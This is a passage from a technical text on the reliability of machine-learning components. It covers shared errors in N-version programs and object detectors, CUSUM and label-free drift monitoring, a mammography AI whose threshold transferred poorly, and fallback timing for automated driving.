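The figures suggest that the benefit of voting falls further short of what independent failures would give as the programs get better, perhaps because good programs fail mainly on inputs that are hard for all of them. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differed and Kelly's inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. The experiment refutes calculations that assume independence, but it does not show that diversity is useless, since an 18-fold improvement is substantial.

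Joseph also objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make *similar* errors. If three programs give three different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and can report a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that delivers no result has also failed. Joseph's view suits a railway signal, which can turn red when the voter finds no majority, but not a flight controller.

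### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original radar specification to coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write, run and correct programs. They used 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language.

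Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

The main mistake was geometrical. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

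Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, which they regard as strong evidence that the technique is useful. But the worst program alone contributes 218 of the 387. The median was zero with or without voting, and the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419.

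The published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen program would then have the shared mistake 37.5% of the time, and at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have it about 31% of the time. Voting removes nearly all the mistakes that only one program makes, but it hardly affects a mistake that more than a third of the programs share.

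Multiple versions may be more useful during testing than in operation. The 27 faultless programs would have disagreed with the other 18 on all 419 inputs, so a comparison would have led engineers to the mistake even without a reference program. Comparing only three programs would be less reliable, since all three could contain the same mistake.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction. The researchers calculated the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent.

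| What varied among the three versions | Share achieved when it was the same | Share achieved when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instruction | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped the most, but even voting among five versions achieved only 44% of the possible improvement. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.91 for five. The best single model reached 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 of the most reliable pair, so it makes sense to test the best single model before adopting a group.

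Failures coincided more on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size. On these inputs, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. Different patterns of failure could also have the same cause. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error. The study excluded the largest frontier models and used only short, precisely specified tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Shared errors also matter when one language model checks another's work.

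### Counting shared errors in object detection

Failures of object detectors are harder to compare, because an image can contain many objects and each detector may miss different ones. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) propose two measures that count objects instead of images. For each image, they list every real object and every false detection by any channel. *Cov_OD* is the share of this list on which at least one channel is right, and *Cer_OD* is the share on which all channels are right. They average both over all images.

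Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, one of them finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is then 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. Cov_OD is an upper limit on what any voting rule can achieve, and Cer_OD is a lower limit. Cov_OD is not the same as a monitor's coverage.

For two channels, the measures are how often both are right, how often they disagree and how often both are wrong. The next table gives these shares for three pairs tested on 2,000 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. YOLO is a family of closely related detectors, while FCOS and SSD have different architectures.

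| Pair | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n with two cameras 0.3 m apart | 76.7% | 7.8% | 15.5% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n with one camera | 75.0% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| FCOS and SSD with one camera | 67.8% | 25.1% | 7.1% |

The average error rate per channel is about 20% in every pair, so if errors were independent, both channels would be wrong about 4% of the time. The two YOLO models are both wrong at nearly four times that rate. FCOS and SSD are both wrong at less than twice that rate, even though they are no more accurate on average. With three channels, all were wrong in 13.1% of cases for three YOLO models and 5.4% for RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD.

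Detectors that shared fewer errors disagreed more often. FCOS and SSD disagreed on a quarter of the listed objects, and a car that braked at every disagreement would make little progress. Nagao and Machida compared three ways of combining the detections: keeping every object that any channel reports, those that at least half report, or only those that all report. They scored the results by mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure for detectors that runs from 0 to 1.

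Keeping only objects reported by at least half of four different models gave a score of 0.609, slightly above the 0.588 of the best single model, RetinaNet. Adding a weaker fifth model reduced the score to 0.559. Extra cameras lowered the score under all three rules, partly because the scoring compared every camera's results with the objects visible from the central camera. A shifted camera sees some of those objects in a different position or not at all.

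Mean average precision does not reflect how dangerous each error is. For a car, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than briefly detecting one who does not exist, which favours keeping every object that any version reports. In the earlier example of three versions and a difficult 1% of inputs, this rule would miss an object only when all three versions miss it, or 10 times per million inputs. That is 100 times fewer misses than with a single version, whereas a majority vote gives 3.6 times fewer. But the car would also react to every version's false detections.

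### Which differences reduce shared errors

Changing the random seed is probably the weakest source of diversity. The seed sets a network's starting values and the order in which it sees the training images. Two networks that differ only in their seed have the same architecture and the same gaps in their data. The closest figure in these experiments is the 27% that Nogueira and colleagues measured for programs generated repeatedly by one language model. It is only a rough guide, since the randomness came from generating the programs and not from training the model.

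Architecture makes a larger difference, as the FCOS and SSD results show, although those models may also differ in training. Rosales and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, using an index that rises as the labels from a group of networks become more varied. Wrong answers are easier to notice when they are more varied. For misclassified photographs overlaid with lines, a group with different architectures scored 0.77, while a group with one architecture and a training method that rewarded varied outputs scored 0.69. In contrast, combining networks derived from a single larger trained network improved accuracy by less than 0.04%.

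Hard images remain hard when the architecture changes. The lines reduced accuracy from 76% to 35% for ResNet50, an older type of network, and from 81% to 61% for a transformer, a newer type. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two networks' difficulty functions differ but probably have a positive covariance. Rosales and colleagues also tested all 364 groups of three that can be formed from 14 models. A majority vote was usually less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker networks could outvote it. Averaging the networks' scores worked better.

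Separate **training data** should help most against mistakes caused by gaps in the data, which no change of architecture can fill. If one data set contains people in reflective clothing at night and the other does not, only the detector trained on the first can learn to recognise them. However, two companies that film the same cities in summer will share many gaps. None of the experiments described here varied training data alone, so they do not show how much separate data helps.

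Different types of sensor often fail for different physical reasons. Low sun can overwhelm a camera but may not affect a lidar, which supplies its own light. Cars that rely on cameras alone, such as Tesla's, lack this protection. The case for mixing sensors rests more on physics than on measurements of how often they fail together, and some conditions, such as dense fog, affect both cameras and lidar. The second sensor must also work where the first does not. In laboratory tests by Bloomfield and colleagues, the golf cart's lidar was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, but it failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly.

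Retraining can reduce existing diversity between channels. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classified computer-network sessions as harmless or as attacks. Accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the network misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right. If a second channel had also misclassified those sessions, the retraining would have created new joint failures. Engineers therefore need to test the channels together after every retraining, as they do with a component and its monitor.

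### Whether diversity is worth its cost

The strongest practical argument for diversity is that it helps even when failures are far from independent. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from experiments with conventional software that a diverse pair typically fails 10 to 100 times less often than a single version. Diversity also reveals errors that nobody has labelled or thought to inject in a test. It can be cheap when suitable products already exist. Baudry and Monperrus describe a system that ran several commercial antivirus programs side by side. It detected 98% of 7,220 malicious files and did better than a single antivirus program in 35% of cases.

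Each extra channel takes development time, computing power and maintenance. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend diversity but warn that it can make a system more complex and give attackers more ways in. Redundancy can also encourage engineers to test less. Avižienis once suggested that combining versions without the usual verification might give high reliability at lower cost, which is unsafe advice if the versions share their mistakes. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates such software requires, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently.

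Whether to build several versions depends largely on what else the money could buy. In the example with a difficult 1% of inputs, three versions reduce failures 3.6-fold. If spending the same amount on training data and tests would reduce one version's failures fivefold, that version would fail less often than the three together. But its remaining failures would still be silent, while diverse channels would disagree on some of theirs. That disagreement is most useful if the system can respond to it safely, for example by slowing down.

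For the obstacle detector, a lidar with a simple geometric algorithm therefore seems a better addition than a third neural network on the same camera. It uses a different sensor and method from the first channel and needs no training data, so fewer causes can affect both. A second network with a different architecture is reasonable where another sensor is impractical, provided engineers measure how often the two networks miss the same objects. Retraining the same network with a new seed takes the least effort, but the evidence gives little reason to expect much protection from it.

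## Detecting performance that declines gradually

Checking individual outputs or comparing two channels can expose a wrong answer, but neither shows whether wrong answers are becoming more common. If a pedestrian detector used to miss 1 person in 100 and now misses 2, the extra misses look like the ones engineers already knew about. Engineers have to count errors over many cases to notice the decline, which requires knowing which outputs were errors.

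### Why a slow decline is hard to see

A gradual failure has no starting event for engineers to find in a log, and the error rate they choose to count as failure is somewhat arbitrary, since 1.9% is hardly better than 2%. Chance also hides small changes. A component with a 1% error rate makes about 10 errors per 1,000 cases on average, but the count in any given 1,000 can easily range from 4 to 16. A count of 15 could therefore come from an unchanged component or from one whose error rate has risen by half.

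Counting errors requires *labels* (verified correct answers), which often arrive late or never. If a reader in the UK's breast screening programme misses a cancer, doctors may find it only when symptoms appear or at the next screening, three years later. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) therefore followed women for 39 months to establish who had cancer. A car's pedestrian detector may never get a label, because nobody records that it missed someone who stepped back onto the pavement. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that engineers often have no labels during operation and watch for changes in the data instead.

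### Changes in the world, the sensor and the component

The right response to a decline depends on what has changed. Naveed and colleagues divide changes in the world into *data drift*, in which the mix of inputs changes, and *concept drift*, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. Pedestrians putting on winter coats cause data drift. Concept drift occurs if a city gives an existing lane marking a new meaning, because the same image now has a different correct answer. Engineers usually need new labelled data to deal with either.

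A sensor's output can change even when what it measures does not. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covers 498 X-ray systems, the majority of those in the UK's breast screening programme. It found differences in image-processing settings and radiation dose, and in software versions over time. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI, but Kelly and colleagues compared their AI system's results on images from two models of machine made by the same manufacturer. The system flagged 10.9% of women for further tests when the images came from the newer model and 6.3% when they came from the older one. To distinguish a sensor change from other causes of declining performance, technicians can compare devices or image the same test object at regular intervals.

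The component itself changes when its maker updates it. Makers of mammography AI do this regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. An update is the easiest change to investigate because it has a known date, and engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored, labelled cases.

Some shifts in the data barely affect a model's performance. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. They tested it on records from each later half-year and found little or no loss of performance. An alarm about the newer data would have prompted unnecessary retraining, which could introduce new errors.

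### The cumulative sum test

When labels are available, the classic way to detect a rise in the error rate is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from the 1950s. Suppose a component's normal error rate, its *baseline*, is 1%, and engineers want to know if it rises to 10%. CUSUM keeps a running score of the evidence for the higher rate. An error is ten times as likely at 10% as at 1%, so each error adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score. A correct answer is slightly less likely at the higher rate (0.90 against 0.99), so each one adds ln(0.90/0.99), or about −0.095. If the score would fall below zero, the test sets it to zero. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

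*Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) gives the rule in general form:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(P₁(xₙ)/P₀(xₙ)))

Here Sₙ is the score after case n, and P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of the result xₙ after and before the change. With a threshold of ln(100,000), or about 11.5, five errors in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. About 24 correct answers cancel one error.

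The reset prevents a good record from delaying the detection of a later decline. At the baseline rate, each case lowers the score by about 0.07 on average. Without the reset, 10,000 ordinary cases would lower it to about −710, and a component that then began to fail 10% of the time would need about 4,900 more cases to bring the score back to zero.

After the change, the score rises on average by

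D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

per case, where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The detection delay is roughly h/D. For a rise from 1% to 10%, D is 0.144, so detection takes about 80 labelled cases. For a rise to 2%, D is only 0.0039, and detection takes about 2,900.

A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of eʰ cases on the average time to a false alarm, where h is the threshold. With a threshold of ln(100,000), an unchanged component therefore triggers an alarm at most once per 100,000 labelled cases on average.

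| Minimum average number of cases to a false alarm | Threshold | Delay for a rise to 10% | Delay for a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 48 | 1,800 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 64 | 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 80 | 2,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 96 | 3,500 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 16 cases to the delay in detecting a rise of nine percentage points in the error rate, and about 590 to the delay for a one-point rise. The size of the decline affects the delay far more. A one-point rise takes 37 times as many cases to detect as a nine-point rise. Small declines can also do more harm before anyone notices them, since the component makes about 29 extra errors before the smaller rise is detected, compared with 7 for the larger one.

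These delays are large-sample approximations and are most accurate when the threshold is high. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* also gives a strict upper limit on the average delay, about 105 cases for the rise to 10% and 3,600 for the rise to 2%. The approximations assume that cases are independent and that engineers know both error rates. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a single pedestrian missed for five frames would trigger an alarm. Engineers could avoid this by counting each encounter with a pedestrian as one case.

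A cleverer test would not help much, because Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible delay for a given average time between false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that "delay" here means the average delay under the least favourable data before the change. Gary Lorden introduced this worst-case measure because no test has the shortest average delay for every possible moment of change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains. The 2,900 cases therefore reflect how little information each labelled case provides about a small rise.

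The proof applies to a sudden change between two known rates, whereas a gradual decline passes through every rate in between. A test designed for a rise to 10% is almost useless against a rise to 2%, because its score tends to fall while the error rate is below about 4%. A test designed for 2% detects a jump to 10%, though it needs about 190 cases where the test designed for 10% needs 80. It therefore makes sense to design the test for the smallest decline that matters.

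Suppose the error rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 10,000 labelled cases, and the test is designed to detect a rate of 2%. For the first 4,400 cases, the rate is below 1.44% and the score does not tend to rise. Ignoring random variation, the alarm comes at around case 10,000, when the error rate has doubled and about 50 extra errors have occurred.

### When labels are few or late

All these delays are measured in labelled cases. If reviewers label only one case in 100, the 2,900 labelled cases needed to detect a rise to 2% require about 290,000 cases in total, during which the component makes about 2,900 extra errors. At 1,000 cases a day, this would take more than nine months. If each label takes three months to arrive, the alarm comes another three months later. Reviewers also have to choose cases at random, because checking only those that led to a complaint or alarm would miss the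 errors nobody noticed.

When true labels are scarce, a second model can make estimates of a component's error rate more precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most cases and a few true labels to correct the resulting estimate. Suppose that, judged by the second model's labels, the component is wrong on 6% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On another 100 cases, it is wrong on 7% by the second model's labels but 9% by the true labels. The second model therefore seems to underestimate the error rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. If both sets of cases come from the same source, the correction removes the bias however poor the second model is, although a poor model makes the estimate less precise.

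Zhang and colleagues define a shift as harmful when the component's average error since deployment exceeds a fixed starting level by more than a set tolerance. Their test raises an alarm only when a cautious lower estimate of the current average exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the starting level plus the tolerance. This keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often engineers check the results. By contrast, an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a week on fresh data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

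The researchers tried the method on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to its images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The method cut the delay by about a fifth compared with the labelled-only test, which is useful but modest. The researchers also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is high for a safety system, and lowering it would lengthen the delay. A test on a language model that answered questions gave a similar result. The average error crossed the limit at step 280, the method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only test raised one at about step 530.

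Averaging errors over the whole period since deployment causes a further delay, not included in those above, because early good performance offsets a later decline. Suppose a component has an error rate of 1% for 10,000 cases, then 2%, and the tolerance is an increase of 0.5 percentage points. The average reaches 1.5% only after another 10,000 cases, so even a perfect monitor of the average would have to wait that long before the shift counted as harmful. CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting its running sum to zero whenever it would go negative.

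### How a moving baseline hides a decline

Engineers often re-estimate the baseline from recent data, because conditions change with the seasons and an old baseline can cause false alarms. But if the component's performance is slowly declining, the updated baseline can decline with it and hide the problem.

Suppose a team compares each month's error rate with the average of the previous three months, and an alarm sounds if the rate is at least 0.5 percentage points higher. If the error rate climbs by 0.1 points a month, each month's rate is only 0.2 points above that average, and the alarm never sounds. After five years, the error rate has gone from 1% to 7%. With a fixed baseline of 1%, the alarm would have sounded in the fifth month.

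CUSUM has the same weakness if engineers keep updating p₀. To avoid this, they can tie the baseline to the error rate that the safety case allows, and change it only when someone decides that a different rate is acceptable. They can still use a recent baseline alongside the fixed one to detect sudden changes. If error rates differ between summer and winter, they can compare each month with the same month in the first year.

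### Monitoring without labels

A monitor without labels can examine only the component's inputs, internal values and outputs. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, as with the lane marking that gets a new meaning, the internal values and outputs also stay the same, so no such monitor can detect the problem. Every method for detecting other changes relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels.

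**Tests for distribution shift** compare recent data with a reference set and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. They rely on a change in the data going with a change in performance. Many such tests require engineers to specify in advance what kind of difference to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) removes this requirement with a method based on an imaginary gambler who, with each new case, bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler cannot reliably get rich, so a large fortune is evidence of a shift. CUSUM also fits this description. In the example with a rise to 10%, the gambler's capital grows tenfold with each error, shrinks by 9% with each correct answer and never drops below 1. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100,000.

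The new method keeps updating its estimate of how the data have changed while controlling the average time to a false alarm. This guarantee is approximate and improves with the size of the reference set, though sets of only 30 examples worked well in the experiments. On three real datasets, one from AI software that writes clinical notes, monitors of this kind detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure at the same false-alarm level. However, an alarm indicates only that the data have changed, and the change may be harmless.

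Shift tests can also miss harmful changes. Nguyen and colleagues tested detection methods on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, on which image classifiers are known to do worse. They gave each method 50 of the new photographs and set its false-alarm rate at 10%. Five methods that measured changes in the data raised an alarm in only 4% to 12% of trials, about the rate expected if nothing had changed.

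**Disagreement between models** tracks performance more closely. Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, trains the network's last layer to represent a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. It then draws many sets of predictions from this range and measures how much they differ from the network's normal predictions. Before deployment, engineers record the largest disagreement for each of many batches of familiar data. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when a new batch produces more disagreement than nearly all of those batches.

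With 50 of the new photographs, D3M raised an alarm in 74% of trials. It detected 99% of harmful shifts in images of lymph tissue from different hospitals and 69% in heart disease records, though the last figure had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repeated runs. With only 10 cases, the three detection rates were 40%, 89% and 38%. D3M raised few alarms about the harmless shift in the hospital records after 2018. But it raised alarms when the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included other ages, where performance clearly fell.

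This approach depends on plausible alternative models making different predictions when the deployed model starts to fail. The formal guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift that engineers cannot fully check without labels. D3M's alternatives share all the network's layers except the last, so if those layers represent an unfamiliar object as a familiar one, the alternatives will probably all give the same wrong answer.

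**Learned predictors of failure** are monitors that engineers train on examples of conditions in which the component performs badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, using a classifier for German speed-limit signs. They combined five levels of artificial haze with five levels of blur to make 25 altered versions of a 4,110-image test set. The classifier was 98% accurate on the original images. Its accuracy was at least 70% on 15 of the altered versions, between 40% and 70% on seven, and below 40% on three. They then trained a second network to predict from a single image which of these three groups it came from, and the network was right 92% of the time.

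This test assumes that artificial haze and blur resemble real haze and blur. The researchers acknowledge that real images vary in more complicated ways and that they still needed to test more realistic examples. The 92% probably also overstates the monitor's performance, because the researchers split the images at random after altering them. Nearly every original photograph must therefore have appeared in both the training and the test data, with different amounts of haze or blur. The monitor learned only about haze and blur, so it may not detect a decline with another cause, such as a new sign design.

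**Estimates by situation** use old labels to predict current performance. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations such as "clear, daytime" and "foggy, dawn or dusk", and counts successes and failures separately for each. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is close to the observed rate when there are many cases and close to one half when there are very few. The method weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs. If the weather data leave the situation uncertain, the method divides each new result between the possible situations according to their probabilities.

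The researchers tested CUBICS on a YOLOv12 detector with labelled images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The poor result in fog does not show in the overall figure, although 22 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Separate figures for each situation also help to explain a decline caused only by a change in the mix of cases, such as more fog in November. Engineers can predict such a decline from weather records, without new labels, if the detector's success rate within each situation has not changed.

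That assumption fails if the detector gets worse, for example because its lens is slowly clouding over. New labels would correct the estimates, but slowly, because CUBICS gives old and new results equal weight. If the share of people found in clear daytime conditions dropped from 65% to 45% for the next 400 people, the estimate would fall only to 63.3%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that old evidence can make the estimates overconfident and suggest discounting it over time. They tested the method on simulated data with constant failure rates and on stored images, so there is no evidence yet of how well it follows a real decline.

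Wrong weather records can also distort the estimates, especially for rare situations. When the researchers deliberately recorded some clear-daytime results as foggy-dawn results, even small amounts of this mislabeling made performance in fog look noticeably better.

### Watching several time scales at once

A monitor that responds quickly to a large failure detects slow decline poorly, so some designs combine monitors that cover different time spans. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes three that run together. A present-time monitor checks whether the current input or output is within its limits. A near-past monitor checks recent values for patterns that no single value reveals, such as an output that has started to oscillate. A near-future monitor extends the current trend to predict whether a value will soon cross its limit.

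They argue that a well-designed system can tolerate a single wrong output but may not tolerate a component that keeps failing, because the longer it fails, the more likely other parts are to fail during the same period. Detecting persistent failure requires some memory of earlier outputs.

Only the present-time monitor has published results. Kaakai and Raffi applied it to a Renault factory, where a learned component judges photographs of welds on rear axles. The monitor used simple rules to detect images that were too dark, too bright or blurred. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, it caught between 90% and 100% of the badly degraded ones, depending on the type of degradation. Between 21% and 32% of its alarms were false. The evaluation measured how well the monitor recognised poor images and did not count misjudged welds, so it does not show how well the design would detect a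 gradual decline.

Once cases are labelled, engineers can use CUSUM to detect both fast and slow declines with little extra delay. They can run one test designed for a rise to 10% and another designed for a rise to 2% on the same cases. If each has a threshold of ln(100,000), the pair could raise false alarms up to twice as often as either test alone. Adding ln 2 to both thresholds compensates for this and increases the delay from 80 to about 84 cases for the first test and from 2,900 to about 3,100 for the second.

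### A breast-screening system with an outdated threshold

Google's AI system for reading mammograms shows that a component can perform well in a large study and still transfer poorly to later use. The system gives each case a score and recommends further tests if the score exceeds a threshold. Kelly and colleagues first tested it on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016 at five UK services. It identified 54.1% of the women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It flagged 6.5% of all women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

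In 2023, the researchers ran the system at 12 London screening sites belonging to two services. The results did not affect any woman's care. The researchers had set the threshold with data from 2016, and after about two weeks they reviewed how many women the system was flagging.

| Share of women flagged | AI, original threshold | First reader | AI, adjusted threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
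| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The system was flagging two to three times as many women as the human readers. In real use, many healthy women would have had unnecessary tests, or human readers would have had to review far more disagreements. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if the true rate at service 1 had been 6.5%, as in the earlier study, the rate among the 1,358 women in the first period would rarely have differed from it by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

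The usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), did not reveal the problem. AUC is the probability that the system scores a case with cancer higher than one without. It was 0.98 in both the stored data and the new data because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but more scores exceed the threshold.

The share of women flagged did reveal the change, and the researchers could calculate that share within days because it requires no cancer diagnoses. It can replace labels only if the share of women who need further tests stays roughly constant. The human readers' figures were a partial check on this, but Kelly and colleagues report that the shift between 2016 and 2023 affected human readers too, and that results varied a lot from week to week.

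The case is better evidence of poor transfer than of gradual decline. Screening equipment and the women attending had probably changed gradually over seven years, but those changes all affected the system at once. The study does not establish which change mattered most. One possible cause is the newer X-ray machine, on which the system had flagged more women in the stored data.

Adjusting the threshold brought the flagged share closer to its target, but repeated adjustments could hide a gradual decline. If the system slowly became worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, staff could keep the flagged share constant while the system missed more cancers. Only confirmed diagnoses would reveal this, and they accumulate slowly. In the stored data, the system missed 8.7% of the cancers that human readers found at screening. If that share doubled, CUSUM with an alarm threshold of ln(1,000) would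 need about 180 such cancers to detect the change. At the rate in the London study, which found 73 cancers among 9,266 women, that means screening roughly 23,000 women. Cancers that the human readers also missed could take another three years to be diagnosed.

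## Responding in time when performance is partly lost

Detecting that a component has got worse helps only if the system can still respond safely in the time left. Aircraft in flight and cars in a fast lane cannot reach a safe state immediately, so they have to keep operating with whatever still works, usually more slowly or with fewer functions, until they reach a place where stopping is acceptable.

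### Continuing to work after a failure

A twin-engine airliner is an example of fail-operational design. If one engine fails, the other can keep the aircraft flying, though lower and more slowly, while the crew diverts to an airport. A car whose obstacle detector has failed likewise needs another way to detect obstacles until it stops.

How reliable that backup must be depends on how long it has to work. Suppose a backup fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. If an aircraft needs three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the backup fails on the way is about 3 in 10,000. For a car that needs 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder, it is less than 1 in a million. A car can therefore use a much less reliable backup than an aircraft. But this calculation assumes that the backup fails at random, and a backup that relies on the same camera as the main system may fail immediately in the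 same fog.

SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state to which a driver or an automated system brings the car when a trip cannot or should not continue. A parking bay is a better place to stop than the hard shoulder, which is better than a live lane, but a car with failed steering may have to stop in its lane. A driverless taxi's automated system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. With partial automation, such as Tesla's FSD, the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary.

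A car can use reduced modes between normal driving and a full stop. Each mode drops a task that the weakened component can no longer do safely. A car with a dirty rear camera can continue in its lane but should not change lanes. A car with a poor forward view can slow down, and an operator can keep it off motorways until the problem is solved.

### The time budget

Before a fallback can act, the monitor has to notice the problem, the system has to pass on the warning, and the driver or backup controller has to take over. These steps must fit into the time available:

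detection delay + warning delay + takeover time < time until it is too late to avoid the hazard

For a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, the right-hand side is (d − v²/(2a))/v, where a is the braking rate. At 25 m/s, with an obstacle 200 m away and braking at 6 m/s², the car has 5.9 seconds before it must start to brake. If detection takes 1 second and the warning another half second, the driver has about 4.4 seconds to take over.

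Many drivers need longer than that. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control in non-emergency conditions. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds for those who had been watching the system and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. In the earlier experiments that the paper reviews, many of them with urgent hazards, drivers took about 3 seconds on average. An average is a poor basis for design because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Even with both hands on the wheel, a driver may need more time to understand what is happening on the road.

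In the example, a driver who takes 2 seconds to start braking stops 60 m short of the obstacle. One who takes 6 seconds starts braking only 12.5 m from it and hits it at nearly 22 m/s.

The car can make a collision less likely by slowing down while it waits for the driver. If it starts braking gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it detects the problem, the driver who takes 6 seconds to respond gets control at 12 m/s with 55 m left and can stop easily. If the driver never responds, the car stops by itself 19 m short of the obstacle. Safety then no longer depends only on the warning, although a car that stops in a live lane creates a new hazard for the traffic behind it.

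UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, normally requires the car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts to stop by itself. It may stop sooner after a severe failure. At 25 m/s, the car covers 250 m in 10 seconds. An interval this long suits a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, but it does not help if low sun has just overwhelmed the car's only forward sensor, because the automated system must remain able to drive throughout.

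Low sun is also a bad time to rely on a person, because it dazzles drivers as well as cameras. As with redundant channels, a common cause, here glare, can disable both the component and its fallback. Thickening fog gives more warning if the monitor tracks the trend instead of waiting for the detector to fail. A slow decline of the kind CUSUM detects may leave people days or weeks to decide what to do.

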